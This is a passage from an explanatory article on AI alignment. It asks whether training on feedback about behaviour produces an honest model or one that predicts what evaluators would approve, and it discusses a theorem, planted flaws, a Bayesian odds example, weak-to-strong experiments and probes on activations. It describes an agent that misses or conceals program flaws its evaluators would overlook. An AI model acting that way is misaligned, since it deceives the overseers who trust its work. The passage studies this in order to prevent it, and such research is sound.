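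This theorem goes further than the earlier result about learnable mistakes, because here every training label is correct. The difficulty comes from situations that training leaves out, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the observer knows what a person would do in every situation.

A developer can bring some of those situations into training by planting flaws that ordinary engineers would miss and labelling the programs correctly. An agent that imitates ordinary engineers would then lose reward, but one that imitates someone who knows about the planted flaws would not. The second agent would still miss or conceal any flaw that this better-informed evaluator would overlook. The theorem therefore applies to this evaluator too, although the two rules may now disagree on far fewer questions.

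### Which rule training favours in practice

The theorem establishes what training may produce, but not how often. Friedl and colleagues summarise it as showing that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour produces an honest agent "with certainty". A strategy could still succeed 99 times in 100. The theorem also depends heavily on the premise of indifference, which real training is unlikely to satisfy because a model starts with knowledge and habits from earlier training, and some rules are easier to learn than others.

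There are reasons to expect a model to favor either rule. The approval rule seems more complicated, since the model has to work out both whether a program is faulty and whether engineers would notice. But a language model has been trained on a vast amount of text in which people express opinions, so approval may be easy for it to predict.

A few informative labels could change which rule a learner favours. Suppose an idealised learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the truth rule over the approval rule, and both rules allow for a 1% chance of a random slip. Correct labels on which the rules agree leave the odds at 9 to 1, however many there are. A label that matches the approval rule but not the truth is 99 times as probable under the approval rule, so two such labels change the odds to about 1,089 to 1 in favour of approval. Two correctly labelled planted flaws would shift the odds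 by the same factor towards the truth rule. Neural networks don't learn in exactly this way, but the example suggests that developers should look first for labels on which the rules disagree.

The experimental results so far are mixed. Students often outperform their weak supervisors, so they don't simply learn to reproduce the supervisor's verdicts. But students in Ye and colleagues' experiments also copied errors, and a character's opinion easily skewed the results of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested.

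Evidence about a model's internal workings could help, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. The theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback on internal workings as future research. The trust network described above is a modest example of using such evidence. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied it to general-knowledge questions from datasets it had not trained on, it scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 92% of the time.

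But the same ambiguity can return when someone trains or checks the tool that reads the activations. If people judge all the training examples correctly, a probe that detects truth will give the same results on them as one that detects what people would believe. Common misconceptions are more useful test cases, since many people believe the wrong answer while researchers know the right one. The 90.9% accuracy on such questions suggests that a language model can distinguish truth from popular belief in at least some cases. Questions that even experts get wrong would be a harder test, but researchers can score it only after someone discovers the right answers.
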